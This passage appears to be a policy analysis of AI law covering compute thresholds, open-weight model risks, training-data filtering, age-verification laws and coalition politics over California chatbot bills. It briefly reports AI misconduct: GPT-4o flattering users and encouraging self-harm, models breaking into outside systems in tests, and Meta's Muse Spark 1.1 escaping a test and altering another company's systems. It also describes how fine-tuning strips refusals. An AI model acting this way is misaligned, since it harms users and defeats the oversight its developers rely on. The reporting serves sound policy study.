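150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

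At full chip speed, the model's training compute would be roughly 1/600 of the threshold in SB 53 and RAISE. The real figure is lower because chips rarely run at full speed during training. Even if training took ten times the reported hours, the estimate would rise only to about 1/60 of the threshold. Fine-tuning for another 1,000 hours on the same chip would add less than 1%.

The table compares Stable Diffusion with Llama 2, a family of open language models that Meta released in 2023. The hours for Llama 2 and the price of $1.80 per chip-hour come from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024).

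| | A100 hours | Most operations possible | Cost at $1.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, first version | 150,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 | $270,000 |
| Llama 2, whole family | 3.3 million | 3.7 × 10^24 | $6 million |
| Legal line, with chips at full speed | 89 million | 10^26 | $160 million |

Legislators could lower the compute threshold enough to cover Stable Diffusion, but it would then also cover Llama 2 and many other language models that cannot generate images. Small developers would have to report on bioweapons risks, and regulators would learn little about child sexual abuse imagery.

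SB 53 also applies to companies whose models cannot produce such images. It would apply in full, for example, to a company that used 10^27 operations to train a closed model that writes only text and code.

SB 53 would not require the developer of even a very large image generator to prevent CSAM. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Abuse images harm victims individually and meet none of these conditions. Legislators who want to cover them have to regulate what a model produces, regardless of what it cost to train, as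 Arkansas did with its "reasonable safeguards" law.

### Why developers cannot take weights back

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw that model from use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

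A hosting site can stop offering a file, but it cannot delete the copies people already have or stop them from sharing those copies directly. Limiting access to a small group is also hard. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who accepted a licence, and the weights leaked almost at once.

The developer also loses most of its ways of noticing and stopping misuse. Users can switch off its filters, and refusals learned in training are not much harder to remove. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has reversed the effects of several methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous material, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

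SB 53 treats a release of weights like any other release. The developer of a frontier model must publish its report before or at the same time as the release, and may then let anyone copy the model. The law calls for large developers to protect unreleased weights from theft, but they can still choose to release them. A hobbyist who later fine-tunes the model probably has no duties under the law.

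### What marginal risk means

A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads may add nothing to what a library offers. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the extra risk that open models create compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They want anyone claiming such a risk to go through six steps:

1. Say who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
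3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this to seven studies of different dangers, and only the one on CSAM covered every step. In that 2023 study, David Thiel, Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff established a baseline by finding that less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion and its descendants, and explained why existing defences such as watermarks would fail. The much weaker study of biological weapons identified a threat but never compared the model's help with what an attacker could find online.

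Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study does not show that a danger is small. Their findings also date from early 2024, when they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws automatically, and judged the marginal risk low. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone create a biological weapon. By August 2026, several companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests. Most of those cases involved closed models, so they are better evidence of what AI can do than of what openness adds. However, the abilities of closed models today are a fair guide to what open models will be able to do later.

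The result also depends on which models the new one is compared with. If each new open model gives an attacker only slightly more help than the last, every release has a low marginal risk, but the total after ten releases may be large. SB 53 partly deals with this. It excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a company can cite a textbook in its defence but not a competitor's open model.

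The framework also leaves out scenarios in which AI itself takes control, which many AI safety groups fear most. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

### Who would restrict weights, and who would not

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a study led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some models might soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. It proposed other ways to get many of the benefits of open release, such as giving outside researchers controlled access. The case for holding such models back is that a company can release a withheld model later but cannot undo a release.

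MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea but would outlaw individual models that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy answers the objection that criminals would get them anyway by arguing that most people need a hosting site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company's servers, and that US law can reach both. This argument is more convincing for the largest language models, which need expensive hardware to run. Kapoor and colleagues point out that popular image generators run on a MacBook or even an iPhone, so a cloud company may not be involved.

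Others favour selective openness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a tiered system in which developers may open a model once they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. It warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Most open models would presumably pass easily. Among the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, so applying the same rule to all of them would make little sense.

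Kapoor's group and Özcan's disagree mainly about who has the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues expect critics of openness to demonstrate an added risk, while Özcan and colleagues expect the developer to demonstrate safety before release. When the evidence is thin, as it still is for biological weapons, Kapoor's rule leads to publication and Özcan's leads to delay.

Kapoor's co-authors included staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, who wrote in a personal capacity. In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly raised concerns about SB 1047's effect on open models.

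Privacy is one of the main arguments for releasing model weights. A person who runs a model at home or on a company's own servers does not have to send anything to the developer, which matters to hospitals, banks and anyone alarmed by the monitoring of chatbot conversations. The same privacy hides a person making abuse images, and when a model runs entirely offline, there seems to be no way to remove that protection without removing it for everyone else.

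Defenders also argue that open weights promote competition and independent scrutiny. Small companies can build on an open model without asking a rival's permission, and whoever adapts it can decide what it should refuse to say, instead of leaving that to a few large developers. Outside researchers can examine how the model works and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues admit that weights alone are not enough for much of this. Studying where a model's biases come from requires its training data, which most developers of open models keep secret, and open weights do little to reduce concentration in the chip market.

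AI safety researchers are on both sides, partly because many of them need open models for their work. Casper and colleagues note in a paper that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let independent teams do safety research on a system close to the frontier. Other researchers worry more that nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to be dangerous in itself. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wanted companies to keep dangerous capabilities behind cloud services, but he is a co-author of Casper's paper, as are Elizabeth Seger, Rishi Bommasani and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face. The paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems and leaves out questions of governance, which is probably why such a mixed group could agree on it.

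### How far open models trail, and the review that leaves them out

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and that the gap had been shrinking. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues estimated the gap at six to twelve months. Both are estimates across many tasks. An earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

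A lag of this size gives governments only a little warning. Anthropic adopted its stronger safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. If the estimates are right, open models of similar general ability were probably available by about May 2026, with no company checking what people asked them. Those models would not necessarily be as capable in biology, which depends on their training data.

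The federal government has nonetheless concentrated on closed models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets officials examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for testing them, and people familiar with it said it exempted American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) and Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) also reported the exemption. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

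Unlike the state laws, the review selects models by ability. Xinhua reports that the review covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" skill in cybersecurity and attack, which developers submit voluntarily. Companies and officials may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means, a common difficulty with capability tests. Open models could come under review later if they make a breakthrough.

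MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared restrictions on Chinese open models. The exemption could have an odd effect at Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a badly configured test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would apparently exempt that version from the review.

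Defenders of the exemption often argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models. This is true, but a closed developer can watch for such attempts and ban the customer. A better answer, which also applies to tests for abuse imagery, is that testers should remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them before release.

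The exemption may not suit the developers it spares. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. If the government later extends the review to open models, large closed companies will already know the rules.

### Filtering training data

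A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Child-protection and AI safety groups both have reason to want this, and it does not require identifying users or reading their messages. Filtering gives open image models little protection, but it seems to work better for technical knowledge in language models.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as the names of pathogens. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version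 sent some of them to a classifier, which returned harmless biology to the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

They then asked the models questions about virology, genetic engineering and related subjects, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Many of the standard questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their general knowledge did not measurably decline.

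More importantly for open weights, the researchers tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text, in 10,000 rounds of adjustment, and the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred rounds. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas filtering continued to work after the same fine-tuning.

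O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because those facts appear in relatively few documents. It does not reliably prevent behaviour such as toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any text. The same reasoning may explain why filtering is difficult for image models, since developers cannot remove every ordinary picture that contributes to an abusive one.

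The protection from filtering has limits. The attack took only about 17 hours on two modern chips, so a well-funded group could go much further. The researchers think good data may be harder to get than computing power; the harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it online. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

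How well the results carry over to frontier models is also uncertain. By a standard rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training each of the models tested took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/4,000 of the legal threshold. Casper and colleagues mention that another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and say comparisons are difficult because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed.

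SB 53 requires developers to list a model's languages and intended uses in a transparency report, but not to disclose anything there about its training data. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of any size to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems, including whether they cleaned it. A developer can comply by stating that it cleaned the data, without reporting what the filter missed.

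## Applying age rules to open software and models run at home

A developer who filters a model's training data changes every copy of the model, including copies people run at home. Age rules, by contrast, require somebody to ask each user's age and turn minors away. When a model runs on a private computer, there are no user accounts, and no company is involved that could do either.

### Who would check ages under the GUARD Act

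The GUARD Act makes a "covered entity" responsible for verifying users' ages. The U.S. Senate committee text defines a covered entity as any person who makes a chatbot publicly available to end consumers, with no exemption for open-source software, small organisations or people who charge nothing. A chatbot can be a "software application" as well as an online service, so a program that runs offline may count as one.

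The table shows who would have to keep a 15-year-old from using the role-play pirate captain, a clear case of an AI companion, if it ran on an open language model.

| Where the captain runs | Covered entity | Basis for the answer | What that party could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own service | The company | The text | Require accounts, check ages, block minors |
| A small website that runs an open model | Whoever operates the website | The text | The same, or block American visitors, or close |
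| A site that only hosts downloads | Perhaps the uploader, perhaps the host, perhaps neither | Interpretation | Check age once before the download, or remove the file |
| A computer at home | Nobody, if its owner keeps the chatbot private | The text, for the owner; interpretation, for whoever supplied the software | A parent can control what a child installs |

A student who rents a server and puts the captain chatbot on a website would have the same duties as Character.AI, even though somebody else trained the model. It is less clear whether the model's developer would share those duties. The developer could argue that it supplied a component and the student made the chatbot, but anyone, including ordinary consumers, could have downloaded the same weights.

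Download sites are the hardest case. A file of weights does nothing until another program loads it, so a host could argue that the file is not a software application. That argument fails for a package that combines the weights with a chat window. The publisher of such a package is probably a covered entity, but the bill's duties are designed for a continuing service with user accounts. An offline program has no accounts to freeze or recheck, and if its code is open, users can delete any check the publisher builds in. A court might read the bill strictly and conclude that nobody may offer an offline companion to the public, or read it leniently and decide that Congress did not have such software in mind.

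Many open models are also general-purpose. If the 15-year-old downloads one and tells it to act as a pirate, she has created the companion herself, and probably nobody has made that companion publicly available.

The bill's two crimes apply to anyone who makes a chatbot "publicly available", and their wording doesn't mention end consumers. Someone who uploads a model fine-tuned for sexual role play might therefore face more legal risk from the crimes than from the account rules. But prosecutors would find it hard to prove that the uploader acted knowingly or recklessly, because an uploader never sees the conversations.

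### How California's age signal works

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts the first duty on operating system providers instead of chatbot providers. Governor Newsom signed amendments to it on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the amended text.

Suppose a mother sets up a laptop for her 14-year-old son. The operating system must ask for his age or birth date, which it converts into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. When he downloads a chatbot app, the app store requests his bracket from the operating system. The app's developer must also request it, from the operating system or the app store, when he downloads and launches the app. The developer learns that he is 13 to 15 but not his birth date.

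From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing his age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. This also applies when he logs in to the same app through the developer's website. If the developer has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must use that information instead.

The age signal doesn't block anything by itself, but developers must use it to comply with other laws. For example, SB 243 gives extra protections to users known to be minors, and the signal should extend them to many children who never mention their age.

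However, nobody verifies the age. The law expects an adult to enter it but doesn't require the operating system to confirm who is typing. It also requires no ID upload or biometric scan, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *California’s Online Age Verification Bill*. The law imposes no liability when someone other than the main user uses the device.

Asking a parent works only if the parent tells the truth, but this weakness was a deliberate trade-off. In April 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) presented the method as a way to avoid the privacy risks of document checks and the errors of age estimation.

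EFF (2026) still considers AB 1043 unconstitutional and expects the fines to push companies into verifying ages anyway. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. But operating system and app store providers that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong age signal, which removes much of their reason to demand ID. The amended text does not require them to block young people from lawful speech, although EFF says the law does.

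An earlier version of the amendments would have extended the system to browsers and websites. Legislators dropped that part by July, and EFF withdrew its opposition to the bill. As a result, a chatbot that exists only as a website, such as the student's pirate chatbot, seems to get no age signal.

### Linux and BSD projects

AB 1043 as first passed covered anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system, so it applied to Linux and the BSD family, free operating systems whose code anyone may copy and change. Volunteers maintain many versions of them, called distributions, and few of these volunteers could pay a fine for each affected child.

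Some developers began building the signal. Dylan Taylor added an optional birth-date field to systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions. Taylor (2026) explains that the field is empty by default and accepts almost any date, including 1 January 1900. Taylor also proposed that installers ask for the date and that a desktop component pass the result to apps. When other developers tried to remove the field, systemd's founder, Lennart Poettering, refused, saying that systemd "enforces zero policy".

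Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu distribution, announced in *Ubuntu's response to California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043)* that lawyers were reviewing the law and that it had no concrete plans on how, or even whether, Ubuntu would change. It's FOSS's *How Linux and BSD Distros Are Responding* describes Fedora developers discussing a file on the user's machine that would hold an age bracket, with no online check. Omarchy and Adenix, two smaller distributions, refused to comply. Stoutner (2026) argued in *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API* that Debian and other distributions should do nothing, because courts would overturn the law or nobody would enforce it.

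System76, which sells Linux computers, pointed out that whoever sets up an account can state any age. "They can lie. They will lie," it wrote, according to It's FOSS. That makes the age signal less effective as protection, but it also means that users would have lost little privacy through compliance.

MidnightBSD, a small volunteer project, changed its licence to bar Californians from using it on desktop computers from 2027. It then extended the ban to residents of any place that requires age verification for operating systems, starting with Brazil. PC Gamer doubted that anyone could enforce this. The project later started building the age signal after all. sk reports in *MidnightBSD Builds Tools to Comply With Age-Verification Laws* that a background service will store birth dates and tell apps only the user's age bracket, and a weekly script will update users' age groups after their birthdays.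 The developers are also considering age ratings for software, beginning with games.

### Exemptions in California and other states

Carl Richell, System76's chief executive, testified on behalf of the open-source community on Colorado's version of the law, according to a Colorado General Assembly hearing record. Colorado then exempted open-source systems, and California did the same in the September amendments. California's exemption covers any person or entity that distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

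This wording could cover much more than Linux. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) notes that the exemption applies to the distributor, not the product. Microsoft publishes its PowerToys utilities for Windows under an open licence, and Google oversees the open-source version of Android. Either could argue that distributing this software exempts the whole company. No court has ruled on this, but the argument would exempt most of the devices the law was written for, and judges usually avoid such strange readings.

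Microsoft also does not seem to be relying on the exemption. Holwerda (2026), in *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories*, reports that two days before Newsom signed the amendments, Microsoft announced a Windows feature for passing age information to apps.

MidnightBSD's licence bars Californians, so it may not let them copy and modify the software. The ban could therefore disqualify the project from the exemption that would have made the ban unnecessary.

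California's exemption also covers only the duties of operating-system providers. The developer of an open-source chat program in an app store must still request an age signal, which an exempt Linux system may not provide. The law has no rule for that case. It probably doesn't cover model weights, because it excludes components that an app store does not offer to consumers as stand-alone programs.

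Colorado's exemption has an extra condition that excludes providers that restrict people from installing modified versions, according to wording quoted in Hall's *The Quiet Clause That May Save Linux From Age‑Verification Laws* (2026). That could exclude a phone maker that publishes its code but locks its phones. The law applies only to providers that run an app store on a commercial basis or preinstall one, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026), and it takes effect in July 2028.

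Illinois has passed similar requirements, and It's FOSS's *Illinois Just Told Every Operating System to Start Reporting Your Kid's Age* asks where the law's open-source exemption is. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that parents only have to provide a child's age under the California, Colorado and Illinois laws, while some other states require parental consent before a minor downloads an app. New York is preparing a stricter draft, according to heise's *No age check for Linux*.

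### CivitAI's withdrawal from the UK

CivitAI, a large site for sharing image models, blocked visitors from the UK on 24 July 2025, just before Ofcom began enforcing age checks under the Online Safety Act. *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, reproduces its notice. CivitAI said it was blocking the UK because a team of its size could not manage biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff. It said it hoped to return.

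The notice overstated one of these burdens, since Ofcom also accepts checks that don't use biometrics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed CivitAI, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But besides checking ages, a site full of user-uploaded models has to assess the risk of illegal content, and CivitAI had banned models of real people only two months earlier.

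A foreign site that blocks British users has done about as much as the UK can demand. In *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026), Ofcom concluded that such a block was the most the Act could achieve against a suicide forum based abroad. Ofcom checks that sites maintain their blocks and do not promote ways around them, such as by linking to VPNs.

There seem to be no public figures on what CivitAI's British users did after the block. It made new downloads harder but did not affect models already on their computers, and users could still look for copies elsewhere. In the forum post *Civitai exits the UK*, one British user, Rawlins, expected to fall back on mainstream models, which Rawlins considered very good but less quirky. A single post proves little about what other users did.

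### Whether age rules push people towards open models

The best evidence for this claim comes from pornography sites. A Washington Post analysis of 90 adult sites in the UK, summarised in Habr's *For 8 months the Online Safety Act has been gloriously defeating abiding*, found that traffic soared at 14 sites that had not introduced age checks, while sites that complied lost users. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, complied for six months, then announced that it would shut out new British visitors, according to 404 Media's *Many UK Users Soon Won't Be Able to Access Pornhub*.

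Running a model at home takes more effort than switching between pornography sites, which takes seconds. A teenager has to find a model, install it and own a computer that can handle it, and the result may be slower and less capable than a company's chatbot. If age rules push teenagers off company chatbots, most will probably go to small websites that serve open models, which are much easier to use. The GUARD Act covers those websites, but one based abroad may ignore the law, or it may block Americans, who can get around the block with a VPN.

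Children and adults also have different reasons to switch to models run at home. An adult who installs one to avoid sending anyone a passport has made a lawful choice that protects privacy. That choice might still be bad for someone who is suicidal, because no company can spot a pattern across conversations or improve its response after a failure. How much protection they lose depends on the model. An unmodified model usually keeps the refusals it learned in training, while an "uncensored" version may have none.

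Legislators can reduce displacement by making checks less annoying. 404 Media reported in May 2026 that Aylo was reopening its sites to British users of Apple devices because the devices now checked users' ages. This suggests that some companies leave a market because of how the law makes them check ages, and might return if someone else does the checking.

### Whether exempting open software makes the rules empty

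Exempting Linux leaves California's law mostly intact, because few children use Linux as their main operating system. A teenager who can replace Windows with Linux could instead type a false birth date into Windows. Enforcing the law against volunteers would achieve little, since anyone can remove the age prompt from open-source code and share the result. The exemption would make the law ineffective only if Microsoft and Google could use it too, and legislators could prevent that by limiting the exemption to the open-source product itself.

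Congress could exempt people who only publish code or weights from the GUARD Act with little loss of protection for children, because these publishers cannot check the age of someone who runs a copy offline. But if it exempted every chatbot built on an open model, a company could run an open-weight companion chatbot on its own website and charge teenagers for it without asking their age.

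## How joint bills and political deals divide the partners

Child-protection groups give up little, and AI safety groups nothing, when an age law exempts open-source software. Other AI deals strain their alliance more, because a company or legislator can often give one camp what it wants by taking something from the other. Both camps have had to respond to such offers in Congress and in California. A Utah bill that tried to serve both ran into a different problem.

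### The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Child-protection groups stood to lose state rules on chatbots, and AI safety groups stood to lose the bills on advanced models that California and New York were considering. Neither camp would have gained anything from the moratorium, so they could easily oppose it together.

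Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a version of the moratorium that might have separated child-protection groups from AI safety advocates. It would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on child safety unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have argued that almost any chatbot law did so. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. If the exemption had been unconditional, some child-protection groups might have stayed neutral, and California might not have been able to enforce a law like SB 53.

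In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, credits the result to popular opposition, voiced by Blackburn and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. He thinks it worked because senators believed it was genuine and not the work of groups with an agenda.

The alliance tried to agree on its goals in Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dated New Orleans, 26–28 January, which combines both camps' aims. It proposes a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and could not exploit children through emotional attachment. Executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited products aimed at children and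 for catastrophes. Everyone would also have rights over their personal data.

The declaration does not mention age checks, encryption, open-weight models or preemption, and its signatories endorse only the "spirit" of its principles. It is a good record of their shared worries, but it would not help them decide which state laws to give up in a negotiation.

The Alliance for a Better Future, which launched in March 2026, is a more conventional lobbying group. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) reports that its policy council includes the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance, and that it expected to spend at least eight figures in its first year. Its opening video showed parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children. Janet Kelly, the chief executive, wants policymakers to consider children,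 workers and creators as well as companies.

This gives AI safety groups an ally with influence among Republicans. But none of the council members Macias lists works mainly on catastrophic risks, so it is unclear what they would do if Congress offered a strong child-safety law and preempted everything else.

### How AB 1064 lost its safety audits

A bill can lose the provisions one partner cares about most as it moves through a legislature. The first version of California's AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit. By September 2025 the bill covered only companion chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) presented the change as an improvement that cut the bill's cost and focused it on the most urgent harms. Two months later, Transformer reported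 that Danny Weiss, the organisation's chief advocacy officer, preferred the original to the "watered-down" bill.

Encode supported the narrowed bill even though it had lost the part most useful for addressing other AI risks. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, called the bill a chance for California's leaders to show that children's safety was "not negotiable". The choice was easy for Encode because it also campaigns on child safety, but an organisation that works only on catastrophic risks would have found little left in the bill to support.

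The narrower bill was also stricter in one respect. A company could not offer a chatbot to children without showing that it was "not foreseeably capable" of harming them, for instance by encouraging self-harm (CalMatters, 2025). A product with a few known faults can pass an audit, but it is very hard to show that a general-purpose chatbot will never fail in a long conversation. This helps explain Governor Gavin Newsom's objection that the bill could lead to a total ban. Removing the audits made the bill cheaper for the state and the industry but left a standard that companies may have been unable to meet.

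OpenAI and large industry groups had lobbied against AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 and signed SB 243, the weaker bill that Common Sense Media had stopped supporting. Less than 24 hours after the veto, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office responded furiously in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

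Weiss was more conciliatory, telling Axios (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025) that the bill had "placed very strict limits" and that its supporters needed to understand the governor's concerns better. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media promised to bring back a stronger bill in 2026.

### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

In November 2025, Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative that would have let voters pass a chatbot law without waiting for the legislature. OpenAI filed a competing one. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Steyer's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both initiatives, if voters approved the two, the one with more votes would win. Common Sense Media therefore faced an expensive campaign against one of the richest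 companies in the state, and could have lost to a law that changed very little.

On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their two initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the text and that OpenAI fully supported it. The measure would have required age assurance, parental controls and independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children, and chatbots that simulate romance with them or make them emotionally dependent. California's attorney general would have enforced it.

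The deal looked good for Common Sense Media, which would have obtained age assurance, one of its main priorities, and regained the audits dropped from AB 1064. But many of its former allies were appalled.

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter to legislators from the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California. They argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer laws. It also protected children only from "severe harms", and they said its definition of that term left out mental and emotional distress. John Bennett, who runs CITED, objected that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had been lobbying alongside Common Sense Media.

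Bennett also worried that a weak law on a fast-changing technology would be very hard to strengthen. Once voters had approved the measure, legislators could have changed it only by a two-thirds vote, so OpenAI could have blocked a change by persuading a little over a third of the members of one chamber.

A separate dispute concerned OpenAI's funding of the campaign. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), an official California filing, lists the campaign committee as "sponsored by OpenAI". But the first emails inviting child-safety organisations to join did not mention the company, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. OpenAI had pledged $10 million and was the committee's only funder as of April. At least two groups withdrew when they learned of OpenAI's backing. One nonprofit leader was left with "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification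 Requirements for AI*.

Common Sense Media did not answer the critics' specific points. It told reporters the measure would be the strongest law of its kind "whether it’s passed by the voters or the legislature". Steyer said he would use any available political tool to get most of what he wanted. The ballot measure may therefore have been partly a way to pressure legislators, although Bennett doubted that too. An advocate who wants leverage usually starts with an extreme demand and bargains down, but Steyer had compromised with the industry first.

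### From the ballot measure to Adam's Law

Common Sense Media met its opponents in February and put the measure on hold. In March, EPIC (2026) joined a coalition letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely, because it would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for its own products. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote. At least seven families had by then sued OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospitalisations.

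The measure never reached the ballot. By July, Common Sense Media and OpenAI had halted it, and legislators were using its framework for two parallel bills, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). At the end of August, legislators passed one of the bills, SB 1119, by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. They named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

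Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* summarises the final text, which answers most of the complaints about the ballot measure.

| Complaint about the ballot measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| It limited families' ability to sue | Families can sue over failures in crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and the prevention of harmful replies |
| It ignored emotional harm | Companies must take reasonable measures against romantic role play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child |
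| Changing it would take a two-thirds vote | Legislators can change it like any other ordinary law |
| A company negotiated the terms with one group | Three legislators negotiated for months with many groups |

The law also intrudes on privacy less than it might have. Companies must use the age signal from California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which starts from an age that someone types in, so adults do not have to show ID. An earlier version would have required companies to alert parents with linked accounts to a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, including severe emotional harm. The final law requires notice when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the company knows that self-harm has occurred, so a teenager who asks a chatbot about sexuality is less likely to set off an alert. EFF asked Newsom to veto a different bill, which restricts "addictive" social media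 features for under-16s.

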